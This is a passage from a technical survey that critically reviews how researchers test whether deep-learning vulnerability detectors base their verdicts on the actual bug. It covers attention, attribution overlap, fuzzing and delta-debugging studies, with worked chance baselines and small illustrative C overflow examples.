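Yan and colleagues conclude that the networks can learn vulnerable patterns to some extent. As support, they cite an average of 83% for ranking the source or the sink in the top half, but a random order would get about 77%. The figures for first place and the first three places support the conclusion better, because all four networks are clearly above chance on both.

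The average rank of source and sink has the opposite pattern. The three networks that read the statements in sequence did worse than a random order, so when one of the two statements ranks high, the other tends to rank low. R-GCN-att, which was at about chance on this measure, favoured the source in all five types of vulnerability the researchers examined separately. This may be sensible, given how the dataset works. In the overflow example, the sink is `data + 1` in the vulnerable sample and in both safe ones, so it can't separate the two classes, whereas the source can, at least when the fix changes it.

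BLSTM-att ranked the fix in the top half less often than chance, although its F1 was about 97%. R-GCN-att ranked the fix highest but had the lowest F1 of the four models. On these artificial programs, then, a model can have a near-perfect score whether or not it ranks the decisive statement highly.

### A study that measured chance

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) included a random baseline in *Beyond Fidelity*. They applied ten attribution methods to seven detectors, five to the graph networks and five to the networks that read tokens in sequence. The test samples came from Big-Vul and from SARD, a US government collection of mostly artificial test programs. Like Fu and Tantithamthavorn, they used only vulnerable samples that the detector had flagged correctly.

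Their measure is *coverage*, the share of tokens or graph nodes in the faulty lines that appear among the $k$ highest-scoring ones, with $k$ set to 1, 3, 5 or 7. They calculate it separately for lines that trigger the vulnerability and lines that the fix changes. In one example, the fix enlarges an array by changing the line that allocates it, while the overflow happens in a call to `memmove` further down.

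The maximum coverage is low when the faulty lines contain many tokens. If they contain twelve tokens and $k$ is 3, even a perfect method can cover only a quarter of them. Choosing tokens at random covers $k/N$ of the faulty tokens on average, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the function, so chance is 1% in a function with 300 tokens. A coverage of 10% would then be ten times chance but less than half of the maximum. Cheng and colleagues calculated the chance level for their data by averaging five random selections of tokens or nodes for each sample, and the maximum by assuming that every chosen token or node was in a faulty line.

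They found that none of the ten methods located the faulty lines well. For instance, GNNExplainer's coverage of the triggering lines ranged from 7% to 64% for the graph network IVDetect on SARD. Part of that range must come from $k$, because seven nodes can cover more lines than one node can. They blame both the attribution methods and the detectors, but coverage alone cannot separate the two causes.

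### Four models and four datasets

In their 2023 study, Steenhoek and colleagues mainly compared the highlighted lines with potentially vulnerable statements (PVSs), including harmless ones. This is a weaker test than comparing them with the exact faulty lines. The list of PVSs covers allocations, calls to `free`, string functions and array accesses, but also every pointer access and every addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

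They trained CodeBERT, LineVul, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, a transformer whose pre-training also uses syntax trees and comments, on each of four datasets: D2A, Devign, Big-Vul and ReVeal. ReVeal has 22,734 functions from Chromium and Debian, about one in ten of them labelled vulnerable. F1 scores ranged from 57% to 68% on D2A, 54% to 59% on Devign, and 39% to 43% on Big-Vul and ReVeal. After the researchers normalised the whitespace, LineVul scored 39% on Big-Vul, compared with 91% in its own paper. The low alignments they report therefore come from mediocre classifiers and aren't evidence about the version of LineVul that scores 91%.

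For each program, let $B$ be the set of tokens that belong to PVSs. The analysis picks a set $M$ of important tokens of the same size and calculates the *intersection over union*:

$$J = \frac{|M \cap B|}{|M \cup B|}$$

Suppose a function has 100 tokens, 25 of which belong to PVSs, and 10 of the 25 highest-scoring tokens are among them. The two sets together contain 40 distinct tokens, so $J$ is 10/40, or 0.25, although 40% of the highest-scoring tokens belong to PVSs. When the two sets are the same size, $J = h/(2-h)$, where $h$ is the share of the highest-scoring tokens that belong to PVSs. A $J$ of 0.10 corresponds to an $h$ of 18%, a $J$ of 0.20 to 33%, and a $J$ of 0.50 to 67%.

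The researchers chose $M$ in three ways:

- **Attribution scores.** They took the tokens with the highest scores from saliency, input times gradient, DeepLift and SHAP, and averaged the four values of $J$. The medians for all models and datasets were between 10% and 20%. On Big-Vul, many functions had no overlap at all.
- **Attention.** In each head of each layer they took the tokens at either end of the strongest attention weights. The medians were again between 10% and 20%. Most single heads scored 20% to 30%, and the best reached 40% on Big-Vul and 50% on D2A.
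- **Interaction matrix.** This is a table with an estimated probability, for every pair of tokens, that the model will attend to one soon after the other. An earlier team had used it to compare language models with the way developers move through code. Steenhoek and colleagues took the tokens involved in the most probable moves. The highest median was around 10%.

On D2A, they repeated the analyses with the *buggy paths*, the steps to the bug that Infer reported. The median overlaps for the attribution scores were 5% or less. They conclude that the models aligned somewhat with potentially vulnerable statements (PVSs) but not at all with buggy paths, and often relied on spurious features instead.

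### Working out chance for the token overlap

Suppose PVS tokens make up a share $p$ of a function's tokens. Of the $|B|$ tokens chosen at random, about $p|B|$ will belong to PVSs. The two sets together then contain $2|B| - p|B|$ tokens, which gives

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p|B|}{2|B| - p|B|} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

If PVS tokens make up a quarter of the code, choosing tokens at random gives an overlap of about 14%, in the middle of the reported medians. Random choice would give the full range of medians, from 10% to 20%, for PVS shares between 18% and 33%.

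Steenhoek and colleagues report neither this baseline nor $p$. A value of a quarter for $p$ is plausible, because much C code consists of pointer accesses and arithmetic. The average D2A function has 111 PVSs. If they all lay within the 512 tokens that the models read, and each contributed at least one token of its own, $p$ would be at least 0.22 and the overlap expected by chance at least 0.12. But in long functions many PVSs lie beyond the limit, so $p$ could be lower. On these figures, the claim that the models aligned even "somewhat" with PVSs is unproven for the attribution scores, and the overlap for the interaction matrix may well be below chance.

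Chance is a less plausible explanation for the overlap of single attention heads, because it would produce a $J$ of 50% only if $p$ were 67%. But CodeBERT has 144 heads, and the best of them will score well on almost any measure. A head that has learned from ordinary code to follow operators such as `->` and `*` would overlap heavily with PVSs without any training on vulnerabilities. Measuring the overlap before fine-tuning could rule this out, but the researchers examined only fine-tuned models.

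If a buggy path covers about a tenth of the function's tokens, chance alone would give a $J$ of about 5%. If it covers a fortieth, chance would give about 1.3%, so 5% would be about four times chance. Unless we know how long the paths are, the low medians can't support the claim that the models failed to align with the paths at all.

Another problem with using PVSs as the target is that a model can find the bug and still have low overlap with them. In a long function, Model C would concentrate on the few PVSs that belong to the bug and give little weight to the other hundred or so, so its $J$ would be low, while Model B's would be high.

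### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues return to whole lines and to the lines that the fix marks as faulty. Their measure, *Detection Alignment* (DA), doesn't need a cut-off such as the top ten, because it uses the score of every line. Let $r_l$ be the score of line $l$ after rescaling to between 0 and 1, and let $g_l$ be 1 if the line is faulty and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$DA = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

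This is the intersection over union again, extended to *fuzzy* sets, to which a line can partly belong. For a faulty line, the minimum is its score and the maximum is 1. For a harmless line, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is its score. So DA is the total score of the faulty lines, divided by the sum of the number of faulty lines and the total score of the harmless ones. It reaches 1 only if every faulty line scores 1 and every harmless line scores 0.

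In the paper's worked example, CodeBERT, trained on Devign, correctly flags a function in which a call to `strcpy` can overflow a buffer. The one faulty line has a rescaled score of 0.354, and the scores of the harmless lines add up to 7.392. DA is 0.354 / 8.392, or 0.042.

The researchers trained three models on each of three datasets and tested all nine on the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the Big-Vul test set. They computed DA with attention from the first and last layers, with AttnLRP and with integrated gradients (IG). A function that the model missed counts as 0. They left out LineVul trained on PrimeVul because its F1 was below 0.01.

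| Trained on | Model | F1 | DA, first layer | DA, last layer | DA, AttnLRP | DA, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Big-Vul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Big-Vul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
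| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | LineVul | – | – | – | – | – |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.0107 | 0.0062 |

No overlap value exceeds 0.14. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most correct "vulnerable" verdicts are due to lines that are not vulnerable, even for models with a very high F1.

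The formula makes that conclusion hard to draw, because a low DA can mean that the scores are spread widely over the function, without any harmless line scoring higher than the faulty one. In a 20-line function where the single faulty line has the highest score, 1, and the other 19 average 0.3, DA is 1 / (1 + 5.7), or 0.149, which is barely above the averages in the table.

If the faulty line in the same function also scored 0.3, as it might if the scores were unrelated to the bug, DA would be 0.045. But a five-line function with two faulty lines has a DA of 0.207 when every line's score averages 0.3. Uninformative scores in a short function can therefore produce a higher DA than a perfect ranking in a longer one. An average over functions of all lengths mixes these cases, and the researchers give no random baseline to separate them. Shuffling the line scores within each function and recomputing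 DA would provide one.

### Missed functions and truncated ones

The models' average alignments are hard to compare because a missed function counts as 0, so each average includes a different number of zeros. Of the models trained on Big-Vul, CodeBERT has an F1 of 0.40 and LineVul 0.91, yet their average first-layer alignments are almost equal, at 0.124 and 0.121. The similar averages don't show that the two models' highlighted lines overlap equally with the faulty lines in the functions they detect.

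A classifier's recall, the share of vulnerable functions it flags, is at least $F1/(2-F1)$, its value when there are no false alarms. That minimum is 25% for CodeBERT and 83% for LineVul. LineVul's alignment on the functions it flagged is therefore between 0.12 and 0.15, while CodeBERT's could be between 0.12 and 0.50, depending on how many functions it missed. Averages over only the flagged functions would make the table much easier to read.

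Truncation, which affected 426 of the 1,055 functions, also lowers DA. A faulty line beyond the cut has no score, so including it in the reference adds 1 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. That is fair for judging what the verdict was based on, but it doesn't show which lines the model relies on when the bug is within its input.

Missed functions can't fully explain why CodeBERT's average alignment on PrimeVul is so close to zero. Its F1 of 0.17 requires a recall of at least 9%, so it must have flagged nearly 100 of the 1,055 functions. An average of 0.0000433 over all 1,055 gives a total alignment of 0.046, which a single function could supply. That total amounts to less than 0.0005 per flagged function, about 250 times less than for the models trained on Big-Vul.

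Attention is very unlikely to produce such values, because every line the model processes gets a positive total and rescaling can turn only the lowest one into 0. Nearly all of the flagged functions would need to have their faulty lines ranked last or past the point where the input is cut off. It seems more likely that the F1 and the alignments in this row come from different sets of verdicts. If CodeBERT had flagged only one of the vulnerable functions, the alignments would make sense, but its F1 could not have exceeded 0.002.

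The gap is smaller for CodeT5. Its F1 of 0.29 implies a recall of at least 17%, so its alignment on flagged functions is at most 0.027 with first-layer attention and 0.063 with AttnLRP. The same model trained on Big-Vul has overall averages of 0.122 with attention and 0.078 with AttnLRP. Missed functions could explain most of the AttnLRP difference if CodeT5 raised hardly any false alarms, but even then they could not explain most of the attention difference.

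The Devign rows come closest to a chance baseline. About 5.6% of the functions in the Big-Vul test set are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every function would have an F1 of 0.11. The three models trained on Devign have F1 scores between 0.10 and 0.13, so they can barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones in this test set. But their alignments are as high as those of the models with an F1 above 0.9, and somewhat higher with AttnLRP and integrated gradients. Flagging more functions may raise their alignments by giving them fewer zeros. Even so, a classifier can reach an alignment of about 0.12 with almost no ability to detect these vulnerabilities.

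## Whether the highlighting methods and the reference lines can be trusted

A low overlap between highlighted and faulty lines may mean that the classifier does not base its verdict on the bug. But the overlap may also be low because the *explainer*, the method that computes the attribution scores, misidentifies what the classifier used, or because the reference lines mark the wrong code.

### Attention as an explanation

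LineVul's ranking assumes that tokens with a lot of attention mattered to the verdict. Jain and Wallace tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using recurrent networks with one attention layer that classified ordinary text. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the change in output when they removed a word, and found generally weak agreement. Shuffling the attention weights among the words, without changing the rest of the network, often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same output, and usually found some. A heatmap of those weights would highlight different words for the same verdict, so it's hard to treat the original heatmap as an explanation of that verdict.

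Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, without checking that a trained network would produce them. So they trained whole networks to copy the original predictions with attention as different as possible, and then fed both sets of weights into a simpler network that read each word without its context. The original weights led to better predictions than the alternative ones, which suggests they carried information about which words mattered. On some datasets, though, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so attention can't explain much there.

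Neither paper settles the question for a network with many attention layers, such as CodeBERT. After the first layer, the vector at the position of `buf` also contains information from other tokens, so attention to that position is no longer attention to `buf` alone. The usual classification layer for CodeBERT reads only the final vector of the first token, a special marker in front of the code, so only the marker's row of last-layer attention weights can affect the verdict. A score that adds up the attention from all rows, like the last-layer score of Pintore and colleagues, therefore consists almost entirely of weights with no effect on the verdict (511 of 512 rows for an input of 512 tokens).

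### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a simple test for any explainer. The tester runs the explainer on one verdict of the trained network, replaces the top layer's weights with random numbers, and runs the explainer again on the same input. The tester then randomizes the next layer down as well, and so on until nothing the network learned is left, comparing each new explanation with the original, for instance by rank correlation. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

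When the upper layers of image classifiers were randomized, plain gradients changed as expected, but the heatmaps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without any training. Failing this test is a strong reason to doubt an explainer, though passing it doesn't prove that the explainer is faithful.

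Warnecke and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Ganz, Rall and colleagues (*Hunting for Truth*, 2023) each compared explainers on vulnerability detectors but didn't report this test. It would be especially worth running on line rankings, which could fail even if the token scores pass. In a transformer with small random weights, attention is nearly even, so every token receives about the same total and a line's sum depends on its number of tokens. In the earlier `printf` function, this would put line 3 first with 15 tokens, line 4 second with 8, and lines 1 and 2 joint last with 6 each. The invented scores for the trained classifier gave the order 3, 4, 2, 1. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.95, even though the scrambled network's weights contain no information about code.

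### Deleting the highlighted code

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for choosing an explainer. *Descriptive accuracy* measures how far the classifier's score falls when the tokens the explainer scored highest are removed. *Sparsity* is high when the explainer gives only a few tokens high scores. The other four concern whether the explainer returns a usable result for every input, gives the same result on every run, works fast enough, and withstands manipulation. None of the six depends on where the bug is. Ganz (2023) notes in *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning* that explanations can be noisy and that small changes in the input can alter them.

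Removing tokens one at a time can miss important ones. If a function contains two calls to `memcpy` and the detector flags it as long as one is present, removing either call leaves the verdict unchanged, so both look irrelevant. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detector Predictions Based on Heuristic Searching* (2021), Zou, Zhu and colleagues therefore search for small combinations of tokens that together change the verdict. They report better results than with existing explainers, especially where tokens depend on one another. They also judge success by descriptive accuracy, so a good result shows that the tokens matter to the detector, but not that they are related to the bug.

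Cheng and colleagues measured both. They define *fidelity* as

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big(f(x_i) - f(x_i^*)\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the detector's probability that sample $i$ is vulnerable, $x_i^*$ is the same sample with its $k$ highest-scoring tokens altered, and $T$ is the number of samples. The table compares fidelity with coverage of the lines that the fix changed. It covers the token-based detector SySeVR, with $k$ set to 7. LIME alters the input at random and fits a linear formula to the resulting verdicts.

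| Explainer | Fidelity, SARD | Coverage, SARD | Fidelity, Big-Vul | Coverage, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Input times gradient | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Maximum coverage | – | 0.86 | – | 0.28 |

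On SARD, altering the seven tokens LIME selects almost eliminates the "vulnerable" verdict, but those tokens achieve only about a quarter of the coverage possible with seven tokens. DeepLift has the lowest fidelity of the five explainers but the highest coverage. On Big-Vul, every explainer beats random tokens on fidelity, but none beats them by more than two points on coverage.

A detector that relies on a shortcut would produce high fidelity with low coverage. Model A, which flags the `printf` line, might give a probability of 0.95 with that line and 0.05 without it. A perfect explainer would highlight line 3 and get a fidelity of 0.90, but its coverage of the faulty write on line 4 would be zero. An explainer that highlighted line 4 would have full coverage but no fidelity, because it would misidentify what the model used. High fidelity with low coverage is therefore evidence against the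 detector, provided that fidelity measures what the detector used.

The comparison may favour LIME, because LIME builds its explanation by altering the input and fidelity measures how well an explainer predicts the effect of alterations. Altered code may also lower the score merely because it looks unlike the training data, although the random tokens suggest that this effect is small here.

Cheng and colleagues reject fidelity as a way to judge explainers of vulnerability detectors. They altered one to three random tokens or graph nodes at a time, 100 times per sample. Depending on the detector, between 43% and 90% of the alterations that flipped the verdict touched neither the lines that trigger the bug nor the lines that the fix changes. But most random alterations miss those lines anyway. If the lines contain a fifth of the tokens, about 65% of random alterations would miss them, so a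 detector whose verdict flips equally easily wherever the code is altered would also give a figure near the middle of that range.

### Finding out whether the detector or the explainer is at fault

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments resembles a milder version of the weight-scrambling test. They built a training set from SARD that pairs each vulnerable function with a repaired version that has the same number of lines, so the two differ mainly in the lines the fix changes. A detector retrained on these pairs should rely more on those lines, and if an explainer is good, its output should reflect that change.

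Several explainers covered more of the fix lines. GradCAM, a gradient method first developed for images, increased its coverage from 40% to 68% on the graph network ReVeal. SHAP's coverage rose from 21% to 34% on a recurrent network that reads whole functions. However, DeepLift's coverage fell from 70% to 58% on IVDetect.

Masking the fix lines provides a check that needs no explainer. After retraining, the drop in probability caused by masking grew from 0.21 to 0.30 for IVDetect and from 0.53 to 0.59 for the recurrent network, but shrank slightly from 0.18 to 0.15 for ReVeal. The explainers and the masking therefore show changes in opposite directions for ReVeal, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. The explainers' results clearly depend on what a detector has learned, but this doesn't show that they reflect it accurately.

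The masking results also help show why explainers often miss the triggering line, where the memory error happens. Before retraining, masking the triggering lines lowered the probability by only 0.03 to 0.14 in the three detectors, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 for the fix lines. The triggering line in SARD often appears unchanged in the safe version, as do the sinks in Yan and colleagues' data.

Cheng and colleagues repaired vulnerable SARD samples by hand, using different fixes from the dataset's own. The detectors recognised only 10% to 32% of these repaired samples as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points fewer than with the original fixes. This suggests that the detectors had learned the dataset's usual repairs and not the conditions for an overflow. The test relies on the detectors' verdicts, so no explainer could have caused or hidden the result. But the published example of a hand repair is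 faulty. It shrinks an array to 50 characters but leaves in place a later write to position 99, so a detector is right to keep flagging it. The paper doesn't report how many other repairs have this kind of problem.

### Checking the highlights against crashes

Ganz and colleagues get their reference by running programs. A *fuzzer* feeds a program many generated inputs to make it crash, and a directed fuzzer steers those inputs towards chosen lines. The researchers aimed the directed fuzzer AFLGo at the ten highest-scoring lines of each vulnerable function, in five one-hour runs. The functions came from 142 vulnerable versions of three open-source projects that were not in the detectors' training data. When the fuzzer caused a crash, the researchers replayed it in a debugger and recorded which highlighted lines ran and how close they were to the crash. They call this record the *local ground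 truth* because it applies only to the code around one crash.

| Source of the highlighted lines | Highlighted lines that ran | Distance to the crash (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 |
| VulDeeLocator's own | 10.5% | 0.094 |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 |
| LineVul's attention | 10.0% | 0.084 |
| GradCAM | 9.3% | 0.097 |
| Random lines | 8.2% | 0.124 |

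Every explainer did better than picking lines at random from the vulnerable function, but only GNNExplainer did much better on the share of highlighted lines that ran. That measure is lenient because a declaration at the top of a function runs before any crash further down, even if it has nothing to do with the crash. Measuring how far the highlighted lines are from the crash partly corrects for this.

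The explainers ranked differently on descriptive accuracy, which measures how much a classifier's verdicts worsen when the highlighted lines are deleted. GradCAM and SmoothGrad scored best on ReVeal, although GradCAM did worst of all the explainers in the crash test. LineVul's attention scored up to 400% better than the separate explainers. Ganz and colleagues compare this to an image classifier that recognises boats by the water around them. Removing the water ruins its verdicts, so an explainer that highlights water gets a high score. They attribute LineVul's result partly to training on the lines changed by fixes, but LineVul learned only from labels for whole functions, so a shortcut in those labels is a more likely cause.

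The crash test can't measure faithfulness, however, because a perfect explainer applied to Model A would send the fuzzer to a harmless `printf` and score poorly. GNNExplainer may have come first because it more accurately identifies the code the detectors relied on, or because it tends to pick code near crashes regardless of what they relied on. The test is more useful for an auditor who wants to know which highlights to read first. It also covers only bugs that a fuzzer can reach and that crash the program.

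### What a fix marks as faulty

Most overlap studies on real code use the lines changed by the fix as their reference lines, but the same bug can have several fixes. In the small function with the ten-slot array, a developer could change `buf[11]` to `buf[9]`, which would mark line 4 as faulty, or enlarge the array, which would mark line 2. A classifier that relied only on the write would get full credit with the first fix and none with the second. If the developer also tidied the `printf` call in the same commit, line 3 would count as faulty too, and Model A would get credit for its shortcut.

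Some bugs leave no line to mark. Ganz and colleagues discuss a vulnerability in libxml2, a library that reads XML files. In simplified form, the vulnerable function does this:

```c
size = xmlStrlen(cur);
ret = xmlRealloc(cur, size + len + 1);
memcpy(&ret[size], add, len);
```

The function appends one string to another. `xmlStrlen` stores the character count in a signed integer, which overflows if the string is long enough, so `size` can be negative. The program then reserves too little memory, and `memcpy` writes outside it. The fix adds a check after the first line that returns early if `size` is negative, and changes no other lines. The fault in the vulnerable version is the missing check between the first and second lines.

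A dataset that marks only changed or deleted lines would mark none here, so Pintore and colleagues' Detection Alignment would be zero whatever the classifier highlighted. Several lines could reasonably be called faulty, such as the one that receives the bad length, the `memcpy` that crashes, or the counter in `xmlStrlen`. The counter is outside the input of a classifier that reads one function at a time. The developers could also have changed the type that `xmlStrlen` returns, which would have put the fix in a different function.

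The explainers differed in which of these candidates they highlighted. GNNExplainer highlighted the allocation, SmoothGrad highlighted the counter and a harmless line near it, and LineVul highlighted the first line, the `memcpy` and an unrelated check. GradCAM highlighted the first line and another that runs only after the crash.

For fixes that add code, Cheng and colleagues also mark lines connected to the change by data or control flow. That would give the libxml2 function some reference lines, but highlighted lines are also more likely to match a larger set by chance. Wrong labels are a bigger problem on Big-Vul. Only about a quarter of its "vulnerable" labels are correct, so most of its reference lines presumably mark harmless changes. A classifier that attended only to real bugs would overlap little with those lines.

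Even so, poor reference lines can't account for every miss. In a function from the download tool curl, the only bug is a wrong subtraction, fixed by changing `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. ReVeal flagged the function, but none of the five explainers that Cheng and colleagues applied highlighted that line.

### Training a second model to find the lines

*LocVul* (Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, 2026) stops using explainers to find faulty lines because explainers inherit whatever misleading patterns a classifier has learned. It trains CodeBERT to flag vulnerable functions and separately trains CodeT5 to write out the reference lines of a vulnerable function. When CodeT5 produces a line that isn't in the function, a program replaces it with the most similar line that is.

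On Big-Vul, with results averaged over ten runs, LocVul put at least one reference line in the first ten for 82.8% of functions, compared with 71.4% for a rebuilt version of LineVul's attention ranking. The difference was larger near the top of the list, where LocVul had a *mean reciprocal rank* of 79% and attention had 44%. This measure gives a function 1 if the first listed line is faulty, 0.5 if the first faulty line is second, and so on, then averages the scores. A reviewer looking for 20% of all faulty lines in the test set would still read almost as much code with LocVul (0.57%) as with attention (0.61%). In about 60% of functions, the lines that CodeT5 wrote matched the reference lines exactly.

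Kalouptsoglou and colleagues attribute the increase from LineVul's original 65% to 71.4% mainly to their removal of functions with missing line labels, on which no ranking could have succeeded. If that were the only difference, about 9% of the functions behind the 65% would have had no reference line. Some of them are presumably cases like the libxml2 one, where the fix only added code. Removing them makes the comparison cleaner, but it means that LocVul's accuracy doesn't cover bugs that consist of a missing check.

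CodeT5 did so well because, unlike the attention ranking, it was trained on examples of reference lines. It may have learned what developers tend to change in a fix, and duplicates in Big-Vul may have let it memorise some answers. Its result still shows that a function's text often contains enough information to predict the reference lines, so unpredictable lines don't fully explain attention's lower score. But CodeT5 chooses lines without access to CodeBERT's weights or scores, so even a perfect list would not be evidence of what CodeBERT based its verdict on.

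## Deleting and altering code to see whether the verdict follows the bug

Researchers can also test a classifier without attribution scores, by changing the code and comparing the verdicts before and after. If the verdict is based on the bug, it should stay the same when a change leaves the bug in place and switch to "safe" when a change removes it. However, someone has to establish whether the changed code still contains the bug, and the changed code may look unlike anything in the training data.

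### Deleting everything the verdict can spare

*Delta debugging* is a way to shrink an input that makes a program fail. Its first use was on bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often came with long web pages full of irrelevant material. Suneja and colleagues replaced the browser with a classifier and the crash with the verdict "vulnerable". Their search starts from a correctly flagged function, treats it as a sequence of tokens, and proceeds like this:

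1. Split the sequence into two equal parts and run the classifier on each part alone. If it still flags one of them, throw away the rest and start again from that part.
2. If it flags neither, remove one part at a time and run the classifier on what remains. If it flags one of these remainders, continue from there.
3. If that fails too, split the sequence into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when the parts are single tokens and none of them can go.

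The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any one of its tokens would either change the verdict or break the program. The search accepts only versions that compile, so the classifier never receives random fragments. It also rejects any version in which the deletions created a new bug.

One of the published examples contains the write `buf[b]=1`, which overflows a buffer when `b` is 10 or more. No half or quarter of the function was a valid program, so the search moved on to eighths and could then delete a harmless `a+3;`. On the 46th attempt, it reached a version from which it could remove no more tokens. That version still contained the overflow, so Suneja and colleagues count this verdict in the model's favour.

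The other example comes from Juliet. In simplified form, the function copies eleven characters into a buffer with room for ten:

```cpp
wchar_t *data = new wchar_t[10];
wchar_t source[11] = SRC_STRING;
size_t i, n;
n = wcslen(source);
for (i = 0; i < n + 1; i++)
    data[i] = source[i];
printWLine(data);
delete [] data;
```

A convolutional network with an F1 of 97% flagged it correctly. The network also flagged the version left at the end of the search:

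```cpp
wchar_t *data = new wchar_t[10];
wchar_t source[11] = SRC_STRING;
size_t i = wcslen(source);
for (;;) { }
(data);
```

Removing the copying statement also removed the overflow, so the network didn't need the faulty write to call the function vulnerable. But the remaining code allocates memory that it never frees and then enters an endless loop, so a "vulnerable" verdict on it isn't absurd.

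### How often the bug survives

Suneja and colleagues ran the search on every vulnerable test function that a classifier had flagged. They divided these true positives ($TP$) into those whose minimal version still contained the original bug ($TP'$) and those whose minimal version did not ($FN'$). With $FN$ for the vulnerable functions that the classifier missed in the first place, *signal-aware recall* is

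$$SAR = \frac{TP'}{TP' + FN' + FN}$$

SAR has the same denominator as recall, the number of vulnerable functions. If a classifier flags 95 of 100 vulnerable functions, and the bug remains in 58 of the 95 minimal versions, recall is 95% and SAR is 58%. Dividing SAR by recall gives the share of correct detections in which the bug remained, which is 61% in this example.

They tested a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph network on s-bAbI, Juliet, and 6,728 functions from GitHub projects, derived from D2A. All results are percentages.

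| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Recall | SAR | SAR / recall | Code deleted, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | Convolutional | 97.5 | 95.4 | 58.4 | 61 | 41 |
| | Recurrent | 97.6 | 95.9 | 59.6 | 62 | 43 |
| | Graph | 99.6 | 99.7 | 62.7 | 63 | 42 |
| Juliet | Convolutional | 97.9 | 99.9 | 77.0 | 77 | 39 |
| | Recurrent | 98.0 | 98.6 | 76.0 | 77 | 39 |
| | Graph | 99.6 | 99.9 | 76.8 | 77 | 39 |
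| GitHub | Convolutional | 60.0 | 54.9 | 46.2 | 84 | 46 |
| | Recurrent | 57.1 | 61.8 | 52.4 | 85 | 46 |
| | Graph | 59.3 | 69.8 | 60.8 | 87 | 44 |

The graph network has a recall of 99.7% on s-bAbI, but in more than a third of its correct detections it would have given the same verdict with the bug deleted. This is strong evidence that its recall does not measure its ability to find overflows.

The bug survived most often with the least accurate classifiers. On the GitHub functions, where accuracy was only 57% to 60%, it survived in 84% to 87% of correct detections. If a classifier had memorised the exact text of every function, its verdict would change at the first deletion. The whole function would then count as minimal, the bug would always survive, and SAR would equal recall. A small gap between recall and SAR may therefore mean only that the verdicts are fragile, although a large gap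 is still informative.

### What can push SAR up or down

Suneja and colleagues describe SAR as an upper bound. The search finds a version from which no single token can be removed, but there may be a smaller flagged version that lacks the bug, and finding it would take an impractical number of tests.

The bound applies to a very strict standard, though. An exhaustive search would fail any classifier that flagged even one bug-free version of the function, however strange. The actual search also tries many versions of each function, and any bug-free one could trigger a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in fifty bug-free versions, and the errors were independent, testing a hundred of them would produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time. The search would then continue from a version without the bug and never restore it. So SAR can also be lower than the share of original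 verdicts that rested on the bug, especially if the classifier makes more mistakes on shortened programs. Running the same search on safe functions that the networks wrongly flagged would help show how readily they flag shortened code, but Suneja and colleagues report results only for correct detections.

The requirement that every version compile, by contrast, raises the ratio. About 14% of the Juliet functions that the convolutional network detected could not shrink at all, mostly because they needed Windows header files that the researchers' Linux machines did not have. Each of these functions presumably counts as its own minimal version, with the bug intact. Without them, the network's ratio would fall from 77% to about 73%.

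Compilation may matter even more than that suggests. On s-bAbI and Juliet, the bug survived in nearly the same functions for all three networks, with overlaps of 91% and 97%, and the search deleted about the same amount of code for each. Suneja and colleagues infer that three very different architectures learned the same quirks of the data. Alternatively, the search may often have stopped because the code would not compile after further deletions, rather than because the network's verdict would change. In that case, some bugs survived only because the program needed those tokens to compile, and SAR would overstate how often the networks relied on the bug.

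SAR also depends on the tool used to look for the bug in the minimal version. Suneja and colleagues used the static analyser Infer. Where Infer's report on the original function did not match the recorded bug, they checked whether the faulty line was still present. Infer can overlook a bug that is still there, which lowers SAR, while the line check counts partial matches, which raises it.

Finally, deletion can't distinguish Model B, which reacts to any buffer access, from Model C, which checks the index. In the function with the ten-slot array, both would keep their verdict until little more than the declaration of `buf` and the write to `buf[11]` remained. Telling them apart would require changing the 11 to a 9, but the search only removes tokens.

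### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Suneja and colleagues tested a graph network with an F1 of 99% on a program that sets `a` to 93 and then writes to position `a` of a 55-slot array. The network correctly flagged the program. They then added the line `a = 43;` after the write. The new line can't undo the overflow, but the verdict changed to "safe", as one would expect if the network compares 43 with 55 and ignores the order of the statements.

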